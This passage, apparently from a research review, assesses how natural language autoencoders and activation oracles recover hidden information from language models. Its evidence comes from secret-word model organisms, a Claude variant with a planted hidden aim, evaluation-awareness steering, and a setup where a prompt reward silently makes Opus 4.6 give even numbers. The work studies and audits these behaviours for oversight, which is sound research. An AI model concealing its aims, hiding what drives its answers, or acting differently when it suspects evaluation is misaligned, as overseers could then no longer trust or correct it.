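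*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* used twelve of these models. Each of four open models had three fine-tuned versions, one concealing "moon", one "ship" and one "snow". The researchers explained the fine-tuned models' activations with NLAs made for the original models, so the AVs had no training on the secret. The hidden word appeared in the explanations at 14% to 27% of token positions, depending on the model, but in only 3 of the 384 transcripts.

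A raw rate like this doesn't show how often an AV would write "moon" anyway, so the researchers compared versions of the same model. Each version received the same system text and question, which contained none of the three words. An AV that was guessing from the text would mention the three words equally often whichever version produced the activation.

| Original model | Explanations that name the version's own word, same text | Explanations that name either of the other two words, same text | Own word ÷ one other word |
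|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.2% | 2.8% | about 9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 22.2% | 0.34% | about 130 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25.3% | 0% | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.5% | 0.27% | about 100 |

The final column is a likelihood ratio, like the one used earlier to weigh a forecast. It divides the rate for the hidden word by the average rate for one particular wrong word. A mention of "moon" in an explanation from Llama is therefore about 100 times as likely when the hidden word is "moon" as when it is one of the other words.

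This is some of the best evidence that an NLA can report information from an activation that is in neither the text nor the explainer's own weights. The AV may still infer part of what it reports. At one position in Gemma 3 12B, the explanation for the "moon" version mentioned the moon and suggested "opposite of the sun" as a continuation. The activation might have contained the word, or it might have contained associations with the night sky from which the AV inferred the word, but the information came from the target in either case.

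The word also appeared in explanations of activations from before the model had written any hints. In Llama 3.3 70B, it appeared in the explanations for 21% of positions in the user's message, compared with 15% in the model's reply.

If an AV gives "moon" as the likely next word, it will almost always be wrong, because the target has learned not to write that word. But the AV may still be right that the target represents the moon.

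### Subtracting the original model

A fine-tuned model and its original have much the same information about a text. Subtracting one activation from the other should therefore remove most of the gist and leave what the fine-tuning added:

Δ = (fine-tuned model's activation) − (original model's activation)

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave such differences to the AVs of the original models. They first tested whether an AV can describe the result of arithmetic on activations. They used about 30,000 word combinations like "king" minus "man" plus "woman", which lands near "queen" in word vectors, and took the activations at the words themselves. The explanations named the expected fourth word 80% to 87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted word.

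They then tested 20 secret-word versions of each of four open models on everyday requests, such as one for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. Explanations of the differences named the secret word for most versions. The word was easiest to recover at positions before the user's request, where the activation depends only on the fixed opening of the conversation, so the request could not have provided a clue.

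The AV receives every vector scaled to the same length, so a small difference between the two models' activations is as strong an input as a large one. This makes the method good at detecting changes, but a word recovered from a difference might have too weak a signal in the whole activation to appear in an explanation of it.

The controls exposed a strong habit in the Qwen2.5-7B explainer. It mentioned "book" in 40% of explanations for versions that concealed some other word. Even if it had named "book" every time for the version that did conceal it, the likelihood ratio would be at most

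1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5

So a high success rate on "book" is weak evidence that the explainer is reading the activations, while a much lower rate on a word it rarely writes can be strong evidence.

Planted words also make it possible to reward an explainer for reading correctly, since the researchers know the answer. Blasi Núñez and colleagues continued the reinforcement learning of two NLAs on activation differences and added a bonus when an explanation contained the right word:

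reward = reconstruction reward + α × (1 if the explanation contains the word, otherwise 0)

The NLA was trained on six secret words and some of the word combinations, then tested on seven words not used in training. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of explanations that named the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%. Mentions of wrong words mostly stayed below 2%, although the NLA developed a tendency to write "snow". The improvement on unused words suggests that the NLA learned to read differences better, not just to repeat the rewarded words. For Gemma 3 12B, the share rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

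How well the method works also depends on how much fine-tuning has changed the activations. NLAs rebuilt the activations of most lightly fine-tuned versions about as well as those of the original. But for Llama 3.3 70B, FVE fell by an average of 0.31 on prompts that asked for the secret. An NLA for Qwen2.5-7B was unusable on a version that had heavy further training on code.

Broader aims were harder to recover than single words. Blasi Núñez and colleagues used three versions of Qwen2.5-7B that other researchers had fine-tuned on harmful advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. An AI agent tried to work out from each tool's output what the fine-tuning had taught the model, and its conclusions were graded from 1 to 5. The average grade was 2.67 with NLA explanations, 3.18 with an activation oracle, and 1.80 when the agent could only question the models. The NLA explanations often began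 with a label such as "Blog-style article tone" and mentioned the harmful subject only in passing, so the agent tended to miss it.

### Hints, unrelated requests and fixed replies

Some tests on secret-word models leave clues in the text. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained versions of Qwen3-8B to conceal one of five words. An oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the right word 93% of the time when given activations from replies that contained hints. But hints are meant to let a reader guess the word, so an oracle that recovers a hint from the activations can guess the word too.

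They therefore added two conditions with less helpful text. In the same-text condition, the prompt led the model to give controlled or uninformative replies, which were meant to leave the oracle fewer clues. Recovery remained strong for models trained to play the game helpfully. In the off-topic condition, the model answered a request unrelated to the game, to test whether the concealed word left a lasting trace.

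Researchers can also use both conditions to measure how often an oracle names a word by habit, if they add one comparison. Suppose an oracle answers "leaf" for 30% of off-topic replies from the model that conceals "leaf". The activations might contain a trace of the word, or the oracle might often answer "leaf" when it has no better guess. Researchers can tell which by giving the oracle the other models' activations on the same replies. If it answers "leaf" for 30% of those too, habit explains the whole rate. If it does so for 2%, most of the answers depend on the concealed word. The comparison of "moon", "ship" and "snow" on identical text works this way.

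### Oracles that stop reporting a word

An oracle trained on the secret-keeping model itself might be expected to read that model best. Bersia and Gaintseva found the reverse. They compared oracles on the models that had trained only on the game and played it helpfully:

| Oracle's training activations came from | Named the exact word |
|---|---|
| The original Qwen3-8B | 94% |
| A model that conceals a different word | 71% |
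| A model that conceals the same word | 35% |

The loss was specific to one word. When a single model concealed both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on a "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and an oracle trained on a "moon" model did the opposite. The differences were smaller for models trained to refuse all requests for the secret, and every oracle did worse on these models.

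Linear probes on the oracle's late activations could identify the missing word far more often than chance, although the oracle did not write it. Removing the oracle's fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23 made the word more probable again. The oracle had apparently received the information and learned not to put it into its answer.

A likely reason is that a trace present in every training activation doesn't help the oracle answer any particular question. If every activation carries a trace of "leaf", but the right answers are about cooking, grammar or the surrounding text, the oracle lowers its loss by ignoring "leaf". NLAs lost the constant sentence about Carthage for a similar reason.

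An auditor who trains an explainer on a suspicious model should therefore be careful with negative results, because the explainer may be least able to report whatever that model represents all the time.

### Confidence as evidence of reading

Oracles give answers with no indication of how reliable they are. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared ways to add one. They tested oracles on secret-word models. Combining 20 possible words, 100 messages to the target and three ways of asking the oracle for the word gave 6,000 samples per oracle. They took activations from the last ten tokens of each message, before the target could reply with a hint.

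The four oracles they tested were right between 17% and 65% of the time. The researchers compared five measures of confidence:

- the probability that the oracle gave to its answer
- how many of twenty sampled answers agreed
- a number from 0 to 100 that the oracle wrote when asked how confident it was
- the probabilities it gave to five labels from "very low" to "very high"
- a direct score for each of the 20 candidate words.

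A confidence measure is calibrated if, for example, answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. When the oracle had to answer freely, agreement among twenty sampled answers was the best-calibrated measure, and five words with known answers were enough to tune it. The confidence score that the oracle wrote was useless. When a model concealed the word "blue", for example, the oracle wrote 100% for both a right and a wrong answer, while agreement among samples was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

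If the auditor can list the candidates, scoring them directly works better still. For each candidate w, the researchers added up the log-probabilities of its tokens to get s_w, then calculated

confidence in w = exp(s_w) ÷ Σ_v exp(s_v)

where the sum runs over all 20 candidates. This raised accuracy on every oracle, in one case to more than double. In a free answer, generic words such as "secret" can take probability away from the right word, and a fixed list prevents this. An oracle can therefore have access to a word that it doesn't write, as Jakkli and colleagues thought possible in their arithmetic test.

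In this task, confidence helps to distinguish reading the activations from guessing because the text contains no clue to the word. A random guess would be right only once in 20 times, so most correct answers must come from the activations, and a measure that tracks correct answers also tracks reading. On ordinary text, correct answers can also come from guessing. An explainer guessing from the gist of the couplet might write "rabbit" in all twenty samples, and the samples would then agree because the word was easy to guess.

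Confidence would be more useful for forecasts if researchers corrected it for the language prior. They could score "rabbit" given the couplet's activation, then subtract its average score given activations from other texts with a similar gist. A high corrected score would mean the couplet's activation favours "rabbit" more than the gist does. Unlike Chen and colleagues' subtraction, this would also remove the gist's contribution.

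### A hidden aim in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used an NLA to audit a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had a hidden aim. The NLA's explanations named the study behind that aim. The study was invented, so no model could know of it from ordinary training data, and the audit looks like a much more realistic version of the secret-word test.

However, they had initialized this NLA from the same variant, so the AV began with the invented study in its weights. It could have read a reference to the study from the activation, or it could have recognized a related topic and recalled the study from its own weights. The second route is a real possibility, because the explainer with fantasy knowledge supplied planted facts for a target that had never learned them.

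This confound may not matter much to an auditor who wants to know what a model has learned. The AV's knowledge of the study came from the variant's training, so the auditor learns something true about the variant when the AV names the study, wherever the AV found it. The confound matters if the auditor wants to know whether the variant was thinking of the study, or acting on the hidden aim, at a particular token.

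Two more experiments could help separate these routes. Researchers could run an NLA made from the ordinary Claude 3.5 Haiku on the variant's activations. Its weights would contain no information about the study, so if it named the study, the information would have to come from the activations. Researchers could also run the variant's NLA on the ordinary model's activations for the same text. If it still named the study, the information would come from the NLA's own weights. The secret-word experiments already use the first arrangement, with NLAs made for the original models.

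### From a planted word to a forecast

The secret-word results show that an AV can pick up a word from the target that neither the text nor the AV's own knowledge suggests. This makes it more plausible that some NLA forecasts on ordinary text come from the activation. But a planted word is easier to read from the activation than a forecast is, for several reasons.

Fine-tuning on a single secret word leaves a trace at many positions, including ones before the user has asked anything. A rhyme the target has chosen for one couplet may be present only at the line break. The trace is also a lasting property of the model, whereas the target computes a forecast from the text it is given. An explainer might detect the trace and miss the forecast. Blasi Núñez and colleagues warn that their models had narrow, known objectives, and leave broader ones to future work.

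The language prior also affects secret words and ordinary text differently. For a secret word, the prior gives the explainer little reason to prefer "moon" to "ship", so even a modest signal in the activation can decide the answer. In ordinary text, the prior usually favours one continuation strongly. If the target predicts that continuation too, a correct forecast could come from the activation or from the explainer's own guess. If the target predicts something else, the explainer has to override its guess, as it would have had to do to report that Mohammad Aziz comes from France. It failed to do so, though perhaps because the activations held too little of the planted fact.

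The success rates for secret words therefore don't transfer to planned rhymes. An NLA that names a secret word at a quarter of positions may detect planned rhymes much more or less often. The likelihood ratios don't transfer either. A ratio of 100 for "moon" depends on how rarely the explainer writes "moon" when it isn't the secret word, but after a line about a carrot, the explainer may write "rabbit" even if the model hasn't planned it.

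Researchers could close much of this gap by planting a forecast instead of a word. They could fine-tune the target to end its couplets on less obvious rhymes, then explain its activations with an NLA made for the original model. The final word should differ from couplet to couplet, because otherwise the AV could succeed by detecting a lasting trace of one word. For the line about the carrot, the original target might write "rabbit" and the fine-tuned one "habit". If the AV predicted each model's word from that model's activation, and did this across many couplets, its predictions would reflect information in the activations about the coming rhyme.

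## Tests that change the activation or the explanation

Planting a forecast by fine-tuning changes the whole target model. Researchers can make a much smaller change by altering one activation during a single run while keeping the text the same. If the explanation changes too, the explainer must have got something from the activation that the text doesn't contain. Researchers can also edit an explanation, turn the edit into a vector and add that vector to the target's activation, but they learn much less from this about how the explainer arrived at its explanation.

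### Steering that the text barely shows

In one test of activation oracles, researchers steered a Qwen3 model with a vector for pirates at strengths from 0 to 1. At each strength they asked the oracle five questions, including what the model was thinking about and whether it was behaving strangely. At a strength of 0.15, the model's text was nearly the same as without steering. The oracle detected a change, but a language model that read only the text did not. By 0.5 the text had changed completely, and at 1.0 it was a string of fours.

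At a strength of 0.15, the oracle can't have recovered the change from the text, so it must have found it in the activations. But it only had to recognize a direction the researchers had added, not anything the target model had computed. Talking like a pirate is also a typical example in the question-answering data for such explainers, so the oracle may have been trained on it. The target model did not go on to write like a pirate at that strength, so a forecast of pirate talk would have been wrong.

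Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used steering to check the NLA's reports that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test. They ran the model on a prompt stating that it was being tested and on a matched control prompt, then subtracted one set of activations from the other. They added the resulting vectors at every layer, scaled to a tenth of the average activation length in the middle layer.

The researchers explained the activations at 50 random tokens in each response and counted the response as aware if a grader found a reference to a test in any of the explanations. On all six evaluations, steering towards awareness raised the share of aware responses and steering away lowered it. This held even for MMLU and GPQA Diamond, two sets of exam questions on which the model's own text showed no awareness.

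So the NLA does respond to the target's internal state. But the researchers steered every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so they had added a representation of testing to the activation the AV received. The AV could name that representation even if it couldn't detect a suspicion that the model had formed by itself. The model also wrote its responses under steering, so the text may have changed along with the activations. Šekrst and Geld add that the measure would change the same way if the state encoded the prompt's artificiality or its benchmark format instead of a belief.

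The scoring rule also magnifies small changes. If each of a response's 50 explanations had an independent 0.2% chance of mentioning a test, about 10% of responses would count as aware (1 − 0.998⁵⁰). At 1% per explanation, about 40% would. The measure can also miss awareness that the model states in its output. In a test where Opus 4.6 had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, it sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but explanations of neighbouring tokens didn't mention this.

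### A suspicion with a visible sign

Steering results are easier to interpret when the target model's suspicion that it is being evaluated has a visible effect. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the sign § in its answer whenever it recognizes an evaluation, without mentioning evaluation in its reasoning. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the sign appeared in 5% of answers. Steering the activations towards evaluation raised the rate to 41%, and steering them towards ordinary use lowered it to 0.2%. When the instructions stated that the model was under evaluation, the rate was 94%.

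Researchers can also use the sign to check a forecast. Donnelly and colleagues gave an activation oracle, trained on the original Qwen3.5-27B, activations from before the sign could appear. They asked it whether the model believed it was in an evaluation and measured how well its answer predicted the sign. The best version of the question had a median AUC of 0.632 across four sets of prompts. An ordinary Qwen3.5-27B without the oracle's training reached 0.580 with its own best version.

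The oracle thus added little, but the activations may not have contained much information. The best linear probe at the same position, just before the model began its reasoning, had a median AUC of only 0.661. A position where a probe reliably predicts the sign would be a fairer test of an explainer.

### From rabbit to mouse

For the couplet, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from the NLA's explanation at the line break, which had predicted "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout. The AR then rebuilt an activation from each version, and the difference gave them a direction:

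Δ = AR(edited explanation) − AR(original explanation)

They added this direction to the target's activation h at the line break only:

h → h + α ‖h‖ Δ ÷ ‖Δ‖

Dividing by ‖Δ‖ removes the length of the edit, so α alone sets the size of the change. At α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation.

At that steering strength and above, Opus 4.6 stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit". Its most common endings were "mouse" and "house", in roughly equal numbers, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were garbled, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

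Neither new word rhymes with "grab it", so the edit didn't make the model choose a different rhyme for the first line, and probably overrode the rhyme. Still, the new word came at the end of the line, several words after the edit, which is some evidence that the state at the line break influences the ending.

The researchers also tried patching the activation directly, replacing it with the AR's reconstruction from the edited explanation, scaled to the original length. This had no effect on Opus 4.6. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an NLA trained at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning, it consistently produced "mouse". The researchers suggest that in Opus 4.6 the plan may matter most at another layer or be spread over several tokens, or that the AR may reconstruct it poorly.

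Steering can succeed where patching fails because it can magnify the edit. Suppose, for illustration, that an edit turned the AR's reconstruction by only 2 degrees. Two vectors of equal length at that angle differ by

2 × sin(1°) ≈ 0.035

of their length. Steering with α = 0.5 would make this difference about fourteen times as large. The mouse edit changed many words and may have turned the reconstruction further, which would make the factor smaller. But if an edit works only when magnified, it is weaker evidence about what the activation originally contained.

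### Writing a direction and reading a plan

Suppose that Opus 4.6 had no plan at the line break and that the AV guessed "rabbit" from the gist. The researchers would still have given the AR one text that repeatedly mentioned rabbits and one that repeatedly mentioned mice. Since the AR's layers come from the target model, the difference between its two outputs would probably point from rabbit-like activations towards mouse-like ones. Adding enough of that difference at the line break could then make the model mention a mouse in the next line.

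The experiment could therefore have had the same result whether the AV got "rabbit" by reading a plan or by guessing. It does show that the AR can write a direction that the target responds to.

Researchers could measure the AV's contribution by leaving it out. They could write "a comic poem about a rabbit" and "a comic poem about a mouse" themselves, pass both through the AR and steer with the difference. If this worked equally well, the mouse result would not be evidence that the AV's explanation was accurate. They could also delete "rabbit" from the explanation without replacing it. If the target then ended on "habit", that rhyme would have come from the target, because the edit would not have supplied a new word.

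In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) applies the same edit-and-rebuild method to reasoning and acknowledges that this control is missing. Vitenko trained a small NLA on Qwen3-1.7B, took explanations at 35 points in one solution where the model was about to doubt itself, and replaced the predicted doubt in each with a sentence about continuing the calculation. Vitenko then averaged the resulting differences into a single direction and added it at paragraph breaks in other solutions.

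This cut the length of the model's output by 45.8% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, while accuracy fell by 0.82 percentage points. Accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points on competition problems. Vitenko didn't test whether generic hand-written texts would have produced a direction that worked as well. At half strength, the direction's balance of length and accuracy fell between those of two published methods that don't use an explainer.

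The AR produces some directions better than others. Reversing Vitenko's direction made the model doubt itself more often, but a direction made by adding doubt to the explanations did not. So an explanation may be accurate even if editing it has no effect.

The unedited explanations provide better evidence about reading. Vitenko compared three kinds of paragraph break in 289 correct solutions:

| Word in the explanation | Next paragraph starts with "Wait" | Next paragraph starts with another expression of doubt | Next paragraph is ordinary |
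|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait" | 43.6% | 12.1% | 1.7% |
| "answer" | 61.6% | 58.1% | 22.5% |

The explanations were about 26 times as likely to contain "Wait" before a paragraph starting with "Wait" as before an ordinary one. An explainer could achieve part of this by guessing, because the model tends to express doubt once it has an answer, and the AV often detected that it had one. But when the next paragraph expressed doubt, explanations were still 3.6 times as likely to contain "Wait" if that paragraph started with "Wait" than if it started with another word, while "answer" was almost equally common in both cases. The AV must have received more specific information than that the model had an answer, though this could have been a detail of the preceding text.

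### From reward to penalty

The edited explanation in the mouse test already contained the desired word, "mouse", so the vector might simply have made that word more likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiment with rewards. A line of code in Opus 4.6's instructions rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd integer between 0 and 100. The model always gave an odd number without the code, but with it the model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward.

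The researchers took explanations at the closing bracket of the tag around the code and changed mentions of reward to penalty, as in "even is penalized". They averaged the resulting direction over five sampled explanations, added it at that token only, and repeated the procedure ten times. Odd answers were more common than with a random vector of the same kind, and every answer was still a number.

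This is stronger evidence of a causal link than the couplet, where the target only had to repeat a word from the edit. Here the edit named no number and included no instruction to choose an odd one. The most natural explanation is that the target combined the penalty with the rule about even numbers and changed its choice accordingly.

But the rule was in the prompt, so the AV could have recovered the code and described it without reading any conclusion the target had drawn, and the edit would have worked just as well. Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker interpretation, in which the vector carries the content of the edit and the model responds as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalized. In that case, the researchers would have added a new instruction without necessarily changing a belief the AV had found.

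A random vector is also a weak control here. The user had asked for an odd number, so anything that made the model more obedient would produce more odd answers. Mentioning punishment might make it more obedient whatever the rule is. A better control would change the explanation to "odd is penalized". The wording is almost the same, but a model that uses the rule should then keep giving even numbers.

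The behaviour itself is also fragile. How often Opus 4.6 gave even numbers depended on the size of the reward, small details of the prompt and even numerical differences between runs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the experiment a toy setting and report that it doesn't seem to replicate on the public API, which outside developers use, so outsiders can't easily check the result.

### Naming an influence without its effect

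The researchers knew the reward had changed Opus 4.6's answers because they had also run the model without it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed*, Sood tested whether explanations of a single run contain the same information.

Sood asked two open models survey questions with and without pressure towards one option, such as a statement that most people had chosen it. A run counted as swayed if the pressure had moved the model's answer to that option. Public NLAs then explained the activation at the last token of the prompt with the pressure in it. A simple classifier tried to recover three facts from the words of the explanations:

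| Fact to recover | AUC |
|---|---|
| Which option the pressure favoured | 0.81–0.92 |
| Which answer the model gave | at least 0.98 |
| Whether the pressure had changed the answer | 0.58–0.60 |

The second row is a very accurate forecast, made before the model had written its answer. But the explanations revealed little about whether the pressure had made a difference. When the pressure came from a stated personal preference, the model's answer alone predicted this as well as the explanation did (0.616 and 0.601).

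The activations held some of the information missing from the explanations. When the pressure came from a supposed majority, a linear probe reached 0.859 and the explanations only 0.577, though the probe had the advantage of being trained on this one question. The explanations did much better on another dataset, at 0.83 to 0.92, but that dataset contained only 32 distinct claims, and the pressure worked far more often there.

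Sood then added to each explanation a sentence correctly stating whether the pressure had affected the model. The AR rebuilt the activation no better with this sentence than with its opposite, and an unrelated sentence worked better than either. Sood hypothesizes that the AV doesn't learn to report such effects because reporting them doesn't improve reconstruction.

An explanation that correctly names a hint, a reward or a planned word may still not show whether what it names affected the output.

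### A decisive test for forecasts

Researchers could change the planned word in the target model's activations, leave the preceding text alone, and check whether the explainer's prediction changes to match. This would help them tell whether the explainer is reading the activations or guessing.

These tests first need an intervention that changes what the target writes. *Where's the Plan?* describes one for Gemma-3-27B. It replaces the activation at the line break after a couplet's first line with the activation from a couplet that has a different rhyme. When the replacement was made at layer 33, 63% of the second lines ended on the new rhyme, although the study used only five pairs of couplets and the 95% interval runs from 48% to 78%. The same replacement had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B, which kept relying on the last word of the first line.

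Other studies also found large differences between models. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, steering rhyme components at the end of the first line changed the rhyme in models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. According to *What's the plan?*, steering at the line break worked in Gemma 2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B.

*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) shows why researchers need to check the target's own continuation. There, replacing the activation strongly suppressed the word the target would have written, but never produced the intended word. An explainer that failed to name the intended word would look unfaithful, even though the target didn't write it either.

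How and where researchers make the change also matters. If they replace the whole activation and then explain the replacement, the explainer also receives the gist of the other couplet and can guess its rhyme. If they add a vector at the layer the NLA reads, the AV may just name what that vector represents, as the oracle may have done with pirates. A vector from the AR would be especially unsuitable because the AV and AR were trained together.

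A narrower change at an earlier layer would avoid these problems. In Gemma-3-27B, *Where's the Plan?* identified five attention heads, in layers 28 and 30, that carry rhyme information from the last word of the first line to the line break. Changing only these heads' outputs at the line break moved 46% of the second lines to the new rhyme. The model has 62 layers, so it would have roughly ten layers to process the change before an NLA read the activation about two-thirds of the way through.

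But those heads may carry only the sound of the first line. An AV that wrongly inferred that the line ended on "fright" could guess "night", so its forecast would change even if the activation contained no plan. Using two endings that both fit the first line, such as "rabbit" and "habit", would prevent this, because a mistake about the sound would not favour either word. This requires finer control than some models allow. In the model from *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, the components could distinguish "-air" from "-out" but not "chair" from "stair". Claude 3.5 Haiku has separate components for "rabbit" and "habit", so it may be a better choice.

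The experiment could then run as follows:

1. Choose many couplets whose first line allows at least two good endings, and sample the target's second line about twenty times for each.
2. Give the first line to a text reader and record the generic ending it predicts.
3. Change the planned word at the line break, at a layer before the one the NLA reads, without using the AR.
4. Sample the target again, and separate the couplets where its ending moved to the new word from those where it did not.
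5. Explain the activation with and without the change, several times each, and count which words the explanations predict as the ending.

Counting words is safer than asking a language model to judge the explanations. When Sood planted a telltale word in one explanation of each pair, the judge picked the right explanation only 43% of the time for one NLA and 70.5% for the other. If p is the share of explanations that predict a word, a suitable score is

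score = [p(new word) − p(generic word)] with the change − [p(new word) − p(generic word)] without it

The score is 0 if the explainer's forecasts don't shift with the change, and 2 if they switch completely from the generic word to the new one. The score has to subtract the unchanged case because "habit" already appeared in two of the nine endings the NLA gave for the carrot couplet.

The table gives the expected forecasts for a couplet where "rabbit" is both the original plan and the generic ending. The last row covers an explainer that names whatever the researchers added, whether or not it became part of a plan.

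| Source of the forecast | No change, target writes "rabbit" | Successful change, target writes "habit" | Failed change, target still writes "rabbit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the plan | "rabbit" | "habit" | "rabbit" |
| Guessing from the gist | "rabbit" | "rabbit" | "rabbit" |
| Blind guessing | Its usual words | Its usual words | Its usual words |
| Naming the added signal | "rabbit" | "habit" | "habit" |

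The middle column distinguishes reading from both kinds of guessing. Changes that don't alter what the target writes help to detect an explainer that names the added signal, though not perfectly, because a target can represent "habit" and still write "rabbit". A random change of the same size would show whether any disturbance makes the explainer stop giving the obvious word.

A high score would not prove that the target had finished choosing its word at the layer the NLA reads. The AV might complete a plan the target had only partly formed, as the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B apparently completed multiplications. Even then, its forecast would depend on the target's state as well as the text, which guessing from the gist can't explain.

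Researchers could also give the AV the difference between the changed and unchanged activations, as Blasi Núñez and colleagues did with pairs of models. This would remove most of the gist and make a small change easier to detect, but only a test on the whole activation can show whether the AV would report the new plan in ordinary use.

No 2026 study appears to have run this test. Researchers have changed a planned rhyme and looked at what the target then wrote, and they have edited an explanation and again looked at what the target wrote. They have not yet changed the planned rhyme and scored an explainer on whether its forecast changes to match.
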